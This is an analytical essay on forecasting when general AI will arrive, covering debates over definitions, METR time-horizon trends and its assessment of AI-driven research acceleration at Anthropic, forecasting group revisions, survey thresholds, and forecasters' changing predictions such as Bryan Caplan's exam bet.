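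Harder exams are better evidence of general ability only if narrow preparation isn't enough to pass them. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that today's reasoning models can automate any field in which they have enough knowledge and an exact way to check answers during training. Olympiad mathematics and many PhD-level problems fit that description. The second tier's tests are therefore much harder for people than the first tier's, but they don't necessarily test a different kind of ability. High scores on the unfamiliar games support Chen and colleagues' view better than an olympiad medal does, but those scores came months after their article.

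### Where the critics disagree about the word

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining general AI to suit existing machines. They say the term originally meant robust competence across a wide range of environments, including new ones, and that good results on known tests were never enough. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, makes a more basic objection to the theory that having a mind is a matter of what a system does. People could dispute that theory even if they fully agreed about what models can do.

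Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, finds an inconsistency in the definition. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, yet when critics point out that humans also control bodies, they call this human-centred bias. They mention the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose disability didn't reduce his intelligence. His case is a good reason not to require a body for intelligence, but it doesn't show that a system without one can do almost everything a human can. *Turing cycles* (2026) argues that the problem lies in asking whether machines have human-level intelligence, because the term covers a tangle of related abilities and machines may have it in one sense and not in another.

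Much of the argument about autonomy is also about what "general intelligence" means. Chen and colleagues accept that models don't form their own goals and usually act only when given a task. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent and still wait for questions. Will Conner replies on Daily Nous that general intelligence may well require forming new goals and adapting to pursue them, and that the comparison doesn't show otherwise. Both sides expect the same behaviour from the same model, so a forecaster can set the disagreement aside unless her definition includes jobs that require someone to decide what needs doing.

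### Where they disagree about the facts

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that models struggle with long chains of reasoning and depend on people to set up their tasks and correct their work. Part of this empirical claim is out of date. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra had to work out the goal for itself. However, the games have fixed rules and a definite end, so they are much more clearly defined than most jobs.

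On reliability, Chen and colleagues say models invent things less often than they used to, and that people also misremember and say false things with confidence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think models make a different kind of mistake from people. In an experiment they describe, people and models judged how trustworthy news sources were. When the evidence was thin, people often lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models still gave confident verdicts. If newer models do this too, their confidence will be a poor guide to when somebody should check their work.

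Some of the other evidence in their reply is weaker. They cite 2023 studies that found AI could do few workplace tasks reliably, and an economist's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent in ten years. The studies concern systems that developers have since replaced, and the estimate is a forecast. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) cites an analysis in which ChatGPT changed 20 to 40 percent of its answers when testers reworded the questions slightly. The same result would be damning in a current model, but somebody would have to repeat the test on one to know whether it still holds.

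People also disagree about whether models can solve problems that are really new. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that the mathematical results up to early 2026 mostly recombined known techniques, and they cite the mathematician Terence Tao in support. Some commenters on Leiter Reports go further and say that language models can only interpolate, or fill in between examples they have seen. Another commenter replies that interpolation is hard even to define, since nobody knows exactly what the training text covers, and by some definitions almost every new input lies outside it. It is more useful to ask whether models can solve particular open problems, because mathematicians can check the proofs. OpenAI claimed a result of this kind for GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

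The two sides are most likely to talk past each other about learning. Critics say that children learn from a few examples while models need enormous amounts of text. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays just as well as one who took a year. Elisa Freschi, a philosopher commenting on Daily Nous, thinks the difference is too large to dismiss this way, and suggests that babies recognise patterns while models rely on the quantity of data.

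The chess comparison covers only how much practice a system needed to reach its current ability. An employer would also want to know whether the system will improve over its first three months on the job. ARC Prize defines a general AI as one that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so slow learning would disqualify a system however much it already knew. Astra learned new games in fewer moves than most of the people who finished them, which is evidence of efficient learning within a single session. Testing learning over months would require giving a model and a new employee the same job, letting both keep what they learn, and comparing how much each improves.

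## From present ability to an arrival date

A forecast of when general AI will arrive depends on how able systems are now, how fast they are improving, and how able a system must be to count as general AI. A conversation with a chatbot is mainly evidence about how able systems are now.

### Threshold, level and rate

Suppose ability can be put on a single scale, which is a big simplification given how uneven language models are. With threshold T, level L and a gain of r points a year,

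years to arrival = (T − L) / r

If the threshold for general AI is 100, the current level is 40 and systems gain 10 points a year, general AI is six years away. Suppose a forecaster who believes this tries a new chatbot and decides that the level is really 50. The effect on her arrival date depends on where the extra 10 points came from.

| What she concludes | Threshold | Level | Gain per year | Years to arrival |
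|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 100 | 40 | 10 | 6 |
| The ability was there all along | 100 | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| The extra points came in the past year, as a one-off | 100 | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| The extra points came in the past year, and that rate will continue | 100 | 50 | 20 | 2.5 |
| The ability was there all along, but good conversation is further from general AI than she thought | 120 | 50 | 10 | 7 |

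Many people have been in the position described in the last row, odd as it may look. Someone who assumed that only a nearly general system could talk this well, and then finds that the chatbot can't learn a job, learns about the threshold for general AI as well as the chatbot's level. She can be more impressed than before and still reasonably expect general AI later than she did.

The transcript would be the same in all these cases. To tell them apart, she has to know how well last year's system would have done on the same questions with equally good prompts.

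If she is unsure of the rate, the average wait is longer than the average rate suggests. Suppose the level is 40, the target is 100, and the gain is equally likely to be 5 or 15 points a year. The average gain of 10 suggests six years, but the wait is either twelve years or four, which average eight.

### What ChatGPT showed in 2022

ChatGPT came from the same family of models as GPT-3, which had been available for two years. Matthew Barnett, who was then working on a model for forecasting AI, had tried to hold a dialogue with GPT-3 and found its replies often incoherent or superficial. After using ChatGPT and reading other people's results, he concluded that GPT-3 had been more capable than he thought, and that he had underestimated how much ability the right prompt or some finetuning could bring out. Few things he had seen from a language model had changed his mind as much.

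This is the second row of the table. The level was higher than Barnett had believed, and much of the ability was old. Such a discovery shortens the forecast, but it can also lower the estimated rate. Take somebody who had put GPT-3 at 20 points in 2020 and put ChatGPT at 40 in 2022. She would infer a gain of 10 points a year and expect general AI in six years. If GPT-3 had really been at 34 with a good prompt, the gain was only 3 points a year, and the remaining 60 points would take twenty years. (Whether the finetuning counts as progress or as elicitation is debatable, so the true figure could lie anywhere between.)

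Others who discussed ChatGPT with Barnett drew different conclusions. One thought it gave everybody what good prompt writers could already get from GPT-3, and was confused that so many people treated it as progress. Another became more worried about AI but kept his median date between 2032 and 2042. He had expected such models to be too incoherent to build on without a better method. He now feared that finetuning and a longer memory might be enough, which he thought more dangerous. His greater worry is consistent with an unchanged date, because a forecaster can change her mind about which route leads to general AI without changing when she expects it to arrive.

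A fourth person thought the model's abilities had grown. He had asked an earlier GPT-3 model whether a window would still have shattered if only one of two stone-throwers had thrown, and got nonsense about half the time, whereas ChatGPT handled such questions well. Somebody else later tried two of his puzzles on three OpenAI models, and all three solved the same one and failed the other. Two puzzles are weak evidence, but giving old and new models the same questions is the right way to check whether an ability is new or only newly discovered.

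### A series of measurements

METR's time horizons do this on a much larger scale. The newsletter Understanding AI lists the length of the tasks that models complete 50 percent of the time. GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, managed tasks of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026.

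Because these numbers multiply rather than add, the formula changes. If the horizon is h now and doubles every d months, it will reach a target H after

d × log₂(H/h)

months. A working month is about 167 hours, so getting there from 12 hours takes 3.8 doublings. METR's original estimate, based on models since 2019, was that horizons double every seven months, which would take 27 months. When METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January with more tasks, it got a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. At 89 days per doubling, the same journey takes 11 months.

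Mistakes about the current level of ability matter less here than mistakes about the growth rate. If METR's prompts had held Claude Opus 4.6 back and its true horizon were 24 hours, the forecast would need one fewer doubling, which would bring the arrival date forward by three months at the fast rate or seven at the slow one. The choice between the two rates changes the date by 16 months, and by more if the target is further away.

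The rate is hard to choose, though. The 89-day estimate uses the most relevant models but also the fewest. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the faster trend, predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, but this can't keep growing faster than total spending once it makes up a sizable share. Even so, the post treats the fast rate as a sign that general AI may be about three years away.

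A forecaster can test whether the trend has changed by fitting several curves to older results and checking which one best predicts the newer results. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

A single model is much weaker evidence of how fast horizons are growing. Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released only two months earlier, but this does not establish that horizons now double every two months. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Opus 4.6 was only slightly above the existing trend and well within the margin of error. At 80 percent success, it was on the trend or slightly below.

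By then METR was running out of long tasks. It could say only that the next big model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes. Todd estimated about 40 hours from the model's score on another index, but the longest task in METR's collection takes 30 hours. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, its estimated horizon depends on a few failures and on the shape of the curve METR fits. Two models with true horizons of 30 and 60 hours might get similar results, and the trend would appear to flatten even if progress had sped up.

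Todd also put Mythos Preview's horizon for 80 percent success at around six hours, which is 2.7 doublings short of the 40-hour horizon for 50 percent success. Even if horizons double every 89 days, someone who needs a system to succeed 80 percent of the time must therefore wait about eight months longer than someone who needs only 50 percent.

### Faster progress and a later date

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used this kind of evidence to revise his forecast of when AI could fully automate AI research and development. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his probability that AI could do this by the start of 2029 from about 25 to 15 percent, and by the start of 2033 from 50 to 45 percent.

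Time horizons grew faster than usual that year, doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. But Greenblatt had thought they could plausibly grow much faster still, because developers were greatly increasing the amount of reinforcement learning. He had thought horizons could reach eight hours by the time GPT-5 appeared. Growth was faster than the trend but slower than in his fastest scenarios, so those scenarios became less likely.

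Working backwards from 2029, he thought AI would probably have to complete month-long tasks at 80 percent success by the start of 2028, which required horizons to double every 96 days. He expected a doubling time of about 170 days and put the chance of the faster rate at around 25 percent. Going from month-long test tasks to automating all research engineering would then probably take more than a year, and automating the rest of AI research might take another three to eighteen months.

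His probability for 2033 fell less because the same results also counted against a slowdown. Progress might have levelled off soon after GPT-4, but by 2025 it hadn't. One reader asked whether he was overreacting to a single release, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as good as possible. Most of Greenblatt's argument rests on the whole year's measurements, so the objection is weaker against him than it would be against someone who had merely found GPT-5 disappointing. The 170-day rate soon looked slow. Starting from GPT-5's three hours, that rate gives a little over six hours for February 2026, about half of METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

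### METR's report on Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, provides a different kind of evidence about the rate. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about fifteen employees to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3, according to the published summary, which thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent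 confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only one way of doing the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But METR thought its estimate could also be too low, if automating more research speeds up progress further.

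METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and said it was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Outsiders can't check the 80 percent estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. Some members of METR's team also disagreed with one another.

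Doubling overall progress requires researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.) Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more training computation. If methods normally contribute a share s of progress and computation grows at its old rate, doubling the total requires methods to improve

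(1 + s) / s

times as fast. This is 3 if s is one half and 2.5 if s is two thirds. Finding better methods also takes computation for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, and improvement in methods is proportional to the square root of each, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration is due to AI, Cotra gets a range of 4 to 9. She then raises the estimate to about 10 because the easiest ideas get used up faster.

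Anthropic's employees had said in informal polls that AI made them up to 12 times as fast, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her own figure. METR considered those polls very weak evidence. Her figure is also sensitive to the assumption that progress in methods grows with the square root of labour. If the exponent were 0.7 instead of 0.5, a 2.5-fold improvement would need 3.7 times the labour rather than 6.25 times. Earlier in 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* had used similar reasoning in the other direction, estimating that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast.

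### The AI Futures Project's revision

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which moved its forecast dates earlier. The group mainly forecasts when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

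They first separated AI's contribution from the rest of the acceleration and got a speed-up of 1.7, which is close to four fifths of a doubling in proportional terms (2^0.8 is 1.74). They then compared this speed-up with the predictions of their existing model, a simulation that they run many times with different assumptions about how AI research works. They had published the model's latest forecasts less than three months earlier. Even with Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, whose forecasts were the most aggressive, fewer than 4 percent of the simulated futures had a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026.

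Next they kept the model unchanged but discarded every simulated future that didn't match the 1.7. In the remaining futures, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. In most of them, AI systems were already about as good as a typical researcher at choosing what to investigate, and further automation then made progress even faster.

They also tried requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. This made the predicted dates later because the futures that matched only the November figure had typically been speeding up more steeply. The predicted dates therefore depend on when the acceleration began as well as how large it is now.

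Besides using the filtered model, Lifland and colleagues extended recent trends in AI's research judgement in a straight line, which gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty. Extending employees' reports of how much faster they worked gave mid-2028. After weighing everything, they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They said the METR report was the biggest reason for the change.

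They had written the update quickly and warned that it might contain modelling errors. They also couldn't work out why their model had been so wrong. This is a problem for the filtering, because a future in the top 4 percent may match METR's figure only by combining several unusual assumptions. If something outside the model caused the speed-up, those futures are a poor guide to what happens next.

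### When an estimate is treated as exact

Discarding every simulated future that doesn't match 1.7 would be right if METR had measured the speed-up exactly. To see how much that precision matters, suppose the futures fall into three groups, with AI-driven speed-ups of about 1.2, about 1.4, and 1.7 or more. The groups have probabilities of 80, 16 and 4 percent, and a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives by the end of 2027 in 15, 40 and 90 percent of the futures in each group, respectively. Lifland and colleagues give the 4 percent as an upper limit, and the other percentages are invented.

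METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is for the total acceleration. If AI accounts for four fifths of it, the range for AI's part is about 1.2 to 2.4. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the truth lies in that range. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the probability of an estimate of 1.7 when the true speed-up is x is proportional to

exp(−(ln 1.7 − ln x)² / (2 × 0.26²))

This gives 0.41 for a true speed-up of 1.2, 0.76 for 1.4 and 1 for 1.7, so the estimate is only about two and a half times as probable in the fastest group as in the slowest.

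| How the forecaster uses the estimate | About 1.2 | About 1.4 | 1.7 or more | Arrival by end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 80% | 16% | 4% | 22% |
| Treats 1.7 as exact | 0% | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Adopts METR's range as her own belief | 15% | 21% | 64% | 68% |
| Treats the range as measurement error and applies Bayes' rule to the model's probabilities | 67% | 25% | 8% | 27% |
| Does the same, but allows a 30% chance that the model is wrong | 48% | 29% | 23% | 39% |

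(In the last row, the three groups are equally likely if the model is wrong.)

The same report can support a probability of 27 percent or of 90. The 27 percent is probably too low. METR's range is its staff's judgement about the truth after weighing their own doubts, and thezvi notes that they hadn't expected much acceleration. Combining that range with a sceptical model therefore counts some of the doubt twice. The model also deserves less trust because it gave the result less than a 4 percent chance. But 90 percent is too high for anyone who takes METR's own uncertainty seriously.

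Small changes to the 1.7 also matter. If AI accounts for 60 percent of the acceleration instead of 80, a doubling implies an AI speed-up of about 1.5. If the acceleration is the 1.4 that METR found using all developers' models, and AI still accounts for 80 percent of it, the speed-up is 1.3, much closer to the estimate in *My picture of the present in AI*. At the higher end of METR's range, 1.7 would be too low.

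Nobody can learn any of this from a chat. Anthropic was measuring models it hadn't yet released, so a customer might have found Claude no more impressive in October 2026 than in July.

### Which threshold the date refers to

A Superhuman AI Researcher might not be able to do any job outside AI research. Lifland and colleagues separately give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Other forecasters give dates decades later, and much of the difference arises because they are forecasting different things.

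Metaculus has a question about when the first "weakly general" AI will be publicly known. A single system has to meet four conditions:

- It passes a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Prize's silver medal.
- It scores at least 90 percent on Winograd schemas, sentences in which common sense determines what a pronoun refers to.
- It matches the 75th percentile of college-bound pupils on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
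- It learns the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, after less than 100 hours of play.

None of these conditions involves doing a job, so a system could meet all four and still fall far short of most definitions of general AI. A very capable system could also fail to qualify, because the Loebner contest has ended, developers have little commercial reason to test their best models on an old video game, and hardly anyone can show that a model trained on much of the internet saw fewer than ten SAT exams.

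The median could move later even while systems improve. If forecasters come to doubt that anyone will run the tests, or expect Metaculus to read the conditions strictly, they should choose a later date even if the latest chatbots impress them more. The passing of time has a similar effect. If a forecaster thinks the question is equally likely to resolve in any year from 2026 to 2031, her median is the end of 2028. If 2026 passes without an answer and she learns nothing else, the remaining years are 2027 to 2031, and her median moves to the middle of 2029.

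In July 2026, Metaculus' list of questions on AGI showed a median forecast of August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for its harder question about the "first general AI system". To meet the harder standard, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose the machine, and direct a robot in assembling a complicated model car. The four-year gap between the medians therefore partly reflects expectations about robotics, and a text conversation with a chatbot provides little evidence about those.

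The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, uses a much higher threshold, requiring AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the forecasters. Both dates assume that general AI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree by then that it existed. Someone who held both median expert views would put the chance of general AI by 2050 at only about 40 percent, so her unconditional median would be later than 2050.

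The arrival date also depends on the system's weakest occupation, because the institute's definition requires ability in every occupation. Suppose the required level is 100 points. A system that averages 80 points across occupations and gains 10 a year will average 100 in two years, but if its weakest occupation is at 20 points and gains 5 a year, it will take sixteen years to meet the definition. A chatbot's behaviour would justify an earlier forecast only if it showed progress in that weakest occupation, and conversation may already be one of the chatbot's strongest skills.

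## How forecasters changed their minds, and how well they did

Few people write down what they expect of a chatbot before they try it, so their later changes of mind are hard to check. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, recorded his expectations. At the end of 2022 his friends were "giddy" about ChatGPT, and his colleague Alex Tabarrok told him AI could already beat most of their economics students. Caplan predicted that ChatGPT would earn a C-minus on one of his exams, the grade he usually gives students who repeat slogans without much understanding.

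### Caplan's midterm

In *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*, Caplan reported that ChatGPT scored 31 out of 100 on his 2022 labour economics midterm, where 35 is a C, 45 a B and 60 an A. It got no points for a question about licensing car mechanics because it missed that licensing reduces the supply of mechanics and so raises their wages. Caplan was "only a little" amazed by the software and said the result reinforced his suspicion that enthusiasts cherry-pick the best output.

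Matthew Barnett, who had been impressed by ChatGPT, thought Caplan was overlooking the trend. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett recalls that ten years earlier a computer usually couldn't give a coherent answer to an economics question, let alone a correct one. The two could agree on ChatGPT's D and still disagree about the future, because Caplan was looking at how capable AI was and Barnett at how fast it was improving.

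In *AI Bet!*, Caplan describes a bet he made with Barnett. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses, with one attempt at each. Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A or A-minus on at least five of them, and otherwise he loses $500. Caplan, who had won 24 bets in a row, argued that at least 95 percent of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver.

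OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. A reader gave it the same exam, and Caplan graded its answers at 73, which was an A and would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan says he would not have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B in 2026 and an even mixture of As and Bs by 2029. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote. He didn't concede the bet, because he still saw a 10 to 15 percent chance of winning by luck.

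His own figures show roughly how far he moved. If an AI in 2029 had an even chance of an A on each exam, independently, it would get at least five As out of six with probability

(6 + 1) / 2⁶ = 7/64, or about 11 percent.

After GPT-4 he put Barnett's chance of winning at 85 to 90 percent, which requires a likelihood ratio of 45 to 75. If the exams tended to go well or badly together, his earlier figure should have been closer to 50 percent, and a ratio of 6 to 9 would be enough. The revision was large for a single exam but reasonable, because he had not expected an A nearly so soon and had tested both models on the same questions.

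Caplan's base rate was arguably less at fault than he thought. Someone who gives a new technology a 5 percent chance of living up to its promises will reach even odds after seeing evidence that is 19 times as likely if the technology will live up to them as if it won't. The problem seems to be that Caplan started from technologies in general and gave little weight to what people already knew about the progress of language models.

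Caplan also considered whether GPT-4 might have read his blog post with the answers. Friends assured him that it had no new training data, but he still gave it a midterm from a course he had never taught before. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (Caplan, 3 April 2023) reported a score of 74 out of 90, the highest in the class. Caplan compared himself to the apostle Thomas, who would not believe in the resurrection until he had touched the wounds.

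The same week, an economist at the University of Rochester got nearly the opposite result. ChatGPT had scored zero on nine questions from recent final exams there. The examiner wrote in *ChatGPT fails economics* (2023) that it should have got at least a few things right. *GPT-4 Fails Economics* reports that the newer model scored 4 out of 90. Anyone who saw only the Rochester results would have concluded that GPT-4 was hardly an improvement.

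GPT-4's answers varied between runs of the same exam. Barnett ran it on the labour midterm himself and gave it 66, trying to mark as strictly as Caplan. One question asked whether severe credit market imperfections would make a selfish person more eager to stay in education. GPT-4 answered "true" for Barnett and "false" for Caplan. Both runs earned an A overall, but the bet allows only one attempt per exam, so this kind of luck could still matter in 2029.

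By early 2025, users of the prediction site Manifold gave Caplan a 7 percent chance of winning, according to a page about another bet, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. Barnett had seen the trend more clearly than Caplan, but in this other bet he and Tamay Besiroglu had bet on slow progress. One of them explained on the page that his timelines had been too long, and that he had not noticed the pair would lose unless past trends slowed down a lot.

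Although Caplan changed his mind about exams, he bets against drastic economic change by 2044 in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) grants that AI has developed much faster than most people expected, but still scoffs at the idea that it will wipe out humanity. These positions are consistent if he thinks that passing exams has little to do with transforming an economy or ending the world. One commenter had similarly objected to the original exam bet, arguing that passing exams has little economic value except to students who want to cheat.

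### Hinton, Hofstadter and Irpan

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's language models, said when he left Google in May 2023 that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He then suggested 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. He changed his mind partly because GPT-4 held far more knowledge than any one person with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain, so he suspected that it had a better way of learning. He also pointed out that many copies of a model can learn from different data and share the results. He could see the breadth of GPT-4's knowledge by using it, but the rest of his argument depended on knowing how such models work.

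In 2022, Douglas Hofstadter used GPT-3's answers to nonsense questions to argue that it understood nothing. A year later, he said in an interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He described how machines had reached, one after another, goals he had once thought remote, from beating the best players at chess and Go to translating between languages and answering difficult questions. This series of achievements is better evidence of the pace of progress than any single conversation, but a fair estimate would also count the goals that machines have not reached.

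Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher, left a more exact record. In August 2020 he published probabilities for AI that matches or exceeds people in at least 95 percent of economically valuable work, and he published new ones in 2024.

| General AI by | Forecast in 2020 | Forecast in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | not given | 10% |
| 2035 | 10% | 25% |
| 2045 | 50% | 50% |
| 2070 | 90% | 90% |

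His odds for 2035 tripled, from 1:9 to 1:3, but his median stayed the same. A survey that recorded only medians would have shown no change.

Irpan considered two hypotheses. Under the first, scaling up existing methods is enough for general AI. Under the second, it isn't, and researchers will need new ideas that may take a long time to find. By 2024 he thought the first was more likely, but he kept his later dates because general AI would still take a while if scaling stopped working. In 2020, he gave general AI a 44 percent chance of arriving by 2045 if it had not arrived by 2035 (40 points out of the remaining 90). In 2024 that fell to 33 percent (25 out of 75), because the absence of general AI by 2035 would now suggest that scaling hadn't been enough.

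In 2020 he wrongly expected it to be much harder than it sounds to turn a text predictor into something that seems to follow a user's intentions. Then researchers finetuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on examples of instructions, and it outperformed an untuned model with 175 billion. Also in 2020, he wrote a story about how general AI might come soon, in which a popular app would earn enough to pay for bigger models. He judged it unlikely, but later wrote, "And then everything I thought was unlikely came true." ChatGPT affected his forecast partly because people were willing to pay for it, which would have been good evidence of future investment even if he had never tried it.

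### Surveys before and after ChatGPT

Irpan, Hinton and Hofstadter are known for revising their forecasts because their revisions were striking and public. Surveys also include people who have never written about AI's future. AI Impacts, a research group, asked AI researchers nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Some respondents are asked when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others are asked when it will be possible to automate every occupation completely. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reaches a 50 percent probability.

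| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The figures for the first two surveys come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) and *Thousand Authors*, a set of university slides on that paper. AI Impacts did not publish the December 2024 results until September 2026; they are summarised in a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The 2016 forecast for every task was 2061, so the forecast hardly moved for six years and then came forward by 13 years in little more than one year.

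The release of ChatGPT between the second and third of these surveys may explain why the combined date moved earlier, but so may a change in who was surveyed. In 2022, AI Impacts contacted people who had published at two conferences. It then expanded to six venues, which nearly quadrupled the number of respondents. If researchers at the four new venues already expected general AI sooner, the combined date would have moved even if nobody had changed their mind. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, which makes it less likely that enthusiasts were overrepresented but doesn't rule out a difference between venues.

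Besides chatbots, researchers in those fourteen months saw better models of other kinds, a rush of investment, and public warnings from people like Hinton. Many researchers also work with the models directly and could see test results that meant more to them than a conversation. The surveys collected forecasts from different people at different times, so they can't separate the effects of these influences.

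The next survey, in December 2024, came fourteen months later and again used six venues. The date for every task moved by five years instead of 13. The smaller shift could mean that ChatGPT was an unusual shock, but it could also mean that the change of venues exaggerated the earlier shift. Only about 10 percent of the researchers invited in 2024 replied. Portfolio reports that the survey probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew names from.

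The wording of the question matters more than any of these shifts. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every occupation. Yet in 2022, researchers asked about occupations gave a date 104 years later than the date for tasks, and in 2024 the gap was 56 years. That is still eleven times as large as the latest change in the date for tasks. Someone relying on the occupation figures would conclude that AI researchers expect general AI at the end of the century.

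The dates also depend on how analysts combine the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts have to fit a curve to each respondent's three pairs and then merge the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. If half the respondents expect general AI around 2035 and half around 2100, the merged curve may cross 50 percent at a date in between that few of them think likely.

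### Forecasts against outcomes

None of these forecasts of general AI can be scored yet, but forecasts of test results can. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares his and other people's predictions with 18 months of progress. In August 2025 he joined a panel of forecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly, which includes AI experts as well as superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events. FrontierMath tests AI on very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests it on difficult programming problems.

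| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% at the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours at the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
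| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters about FrontierMath, and his forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was well above the averages for experts, superforecasters and the public. Their forecasts therefore missed by even more than his. He thinks superforecasters and the public did worst, and AI experts did somewhat better.

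An earlier tournament had a similar result. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Superforecasters said 2.3 percent and AI experts said 8.6 percent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

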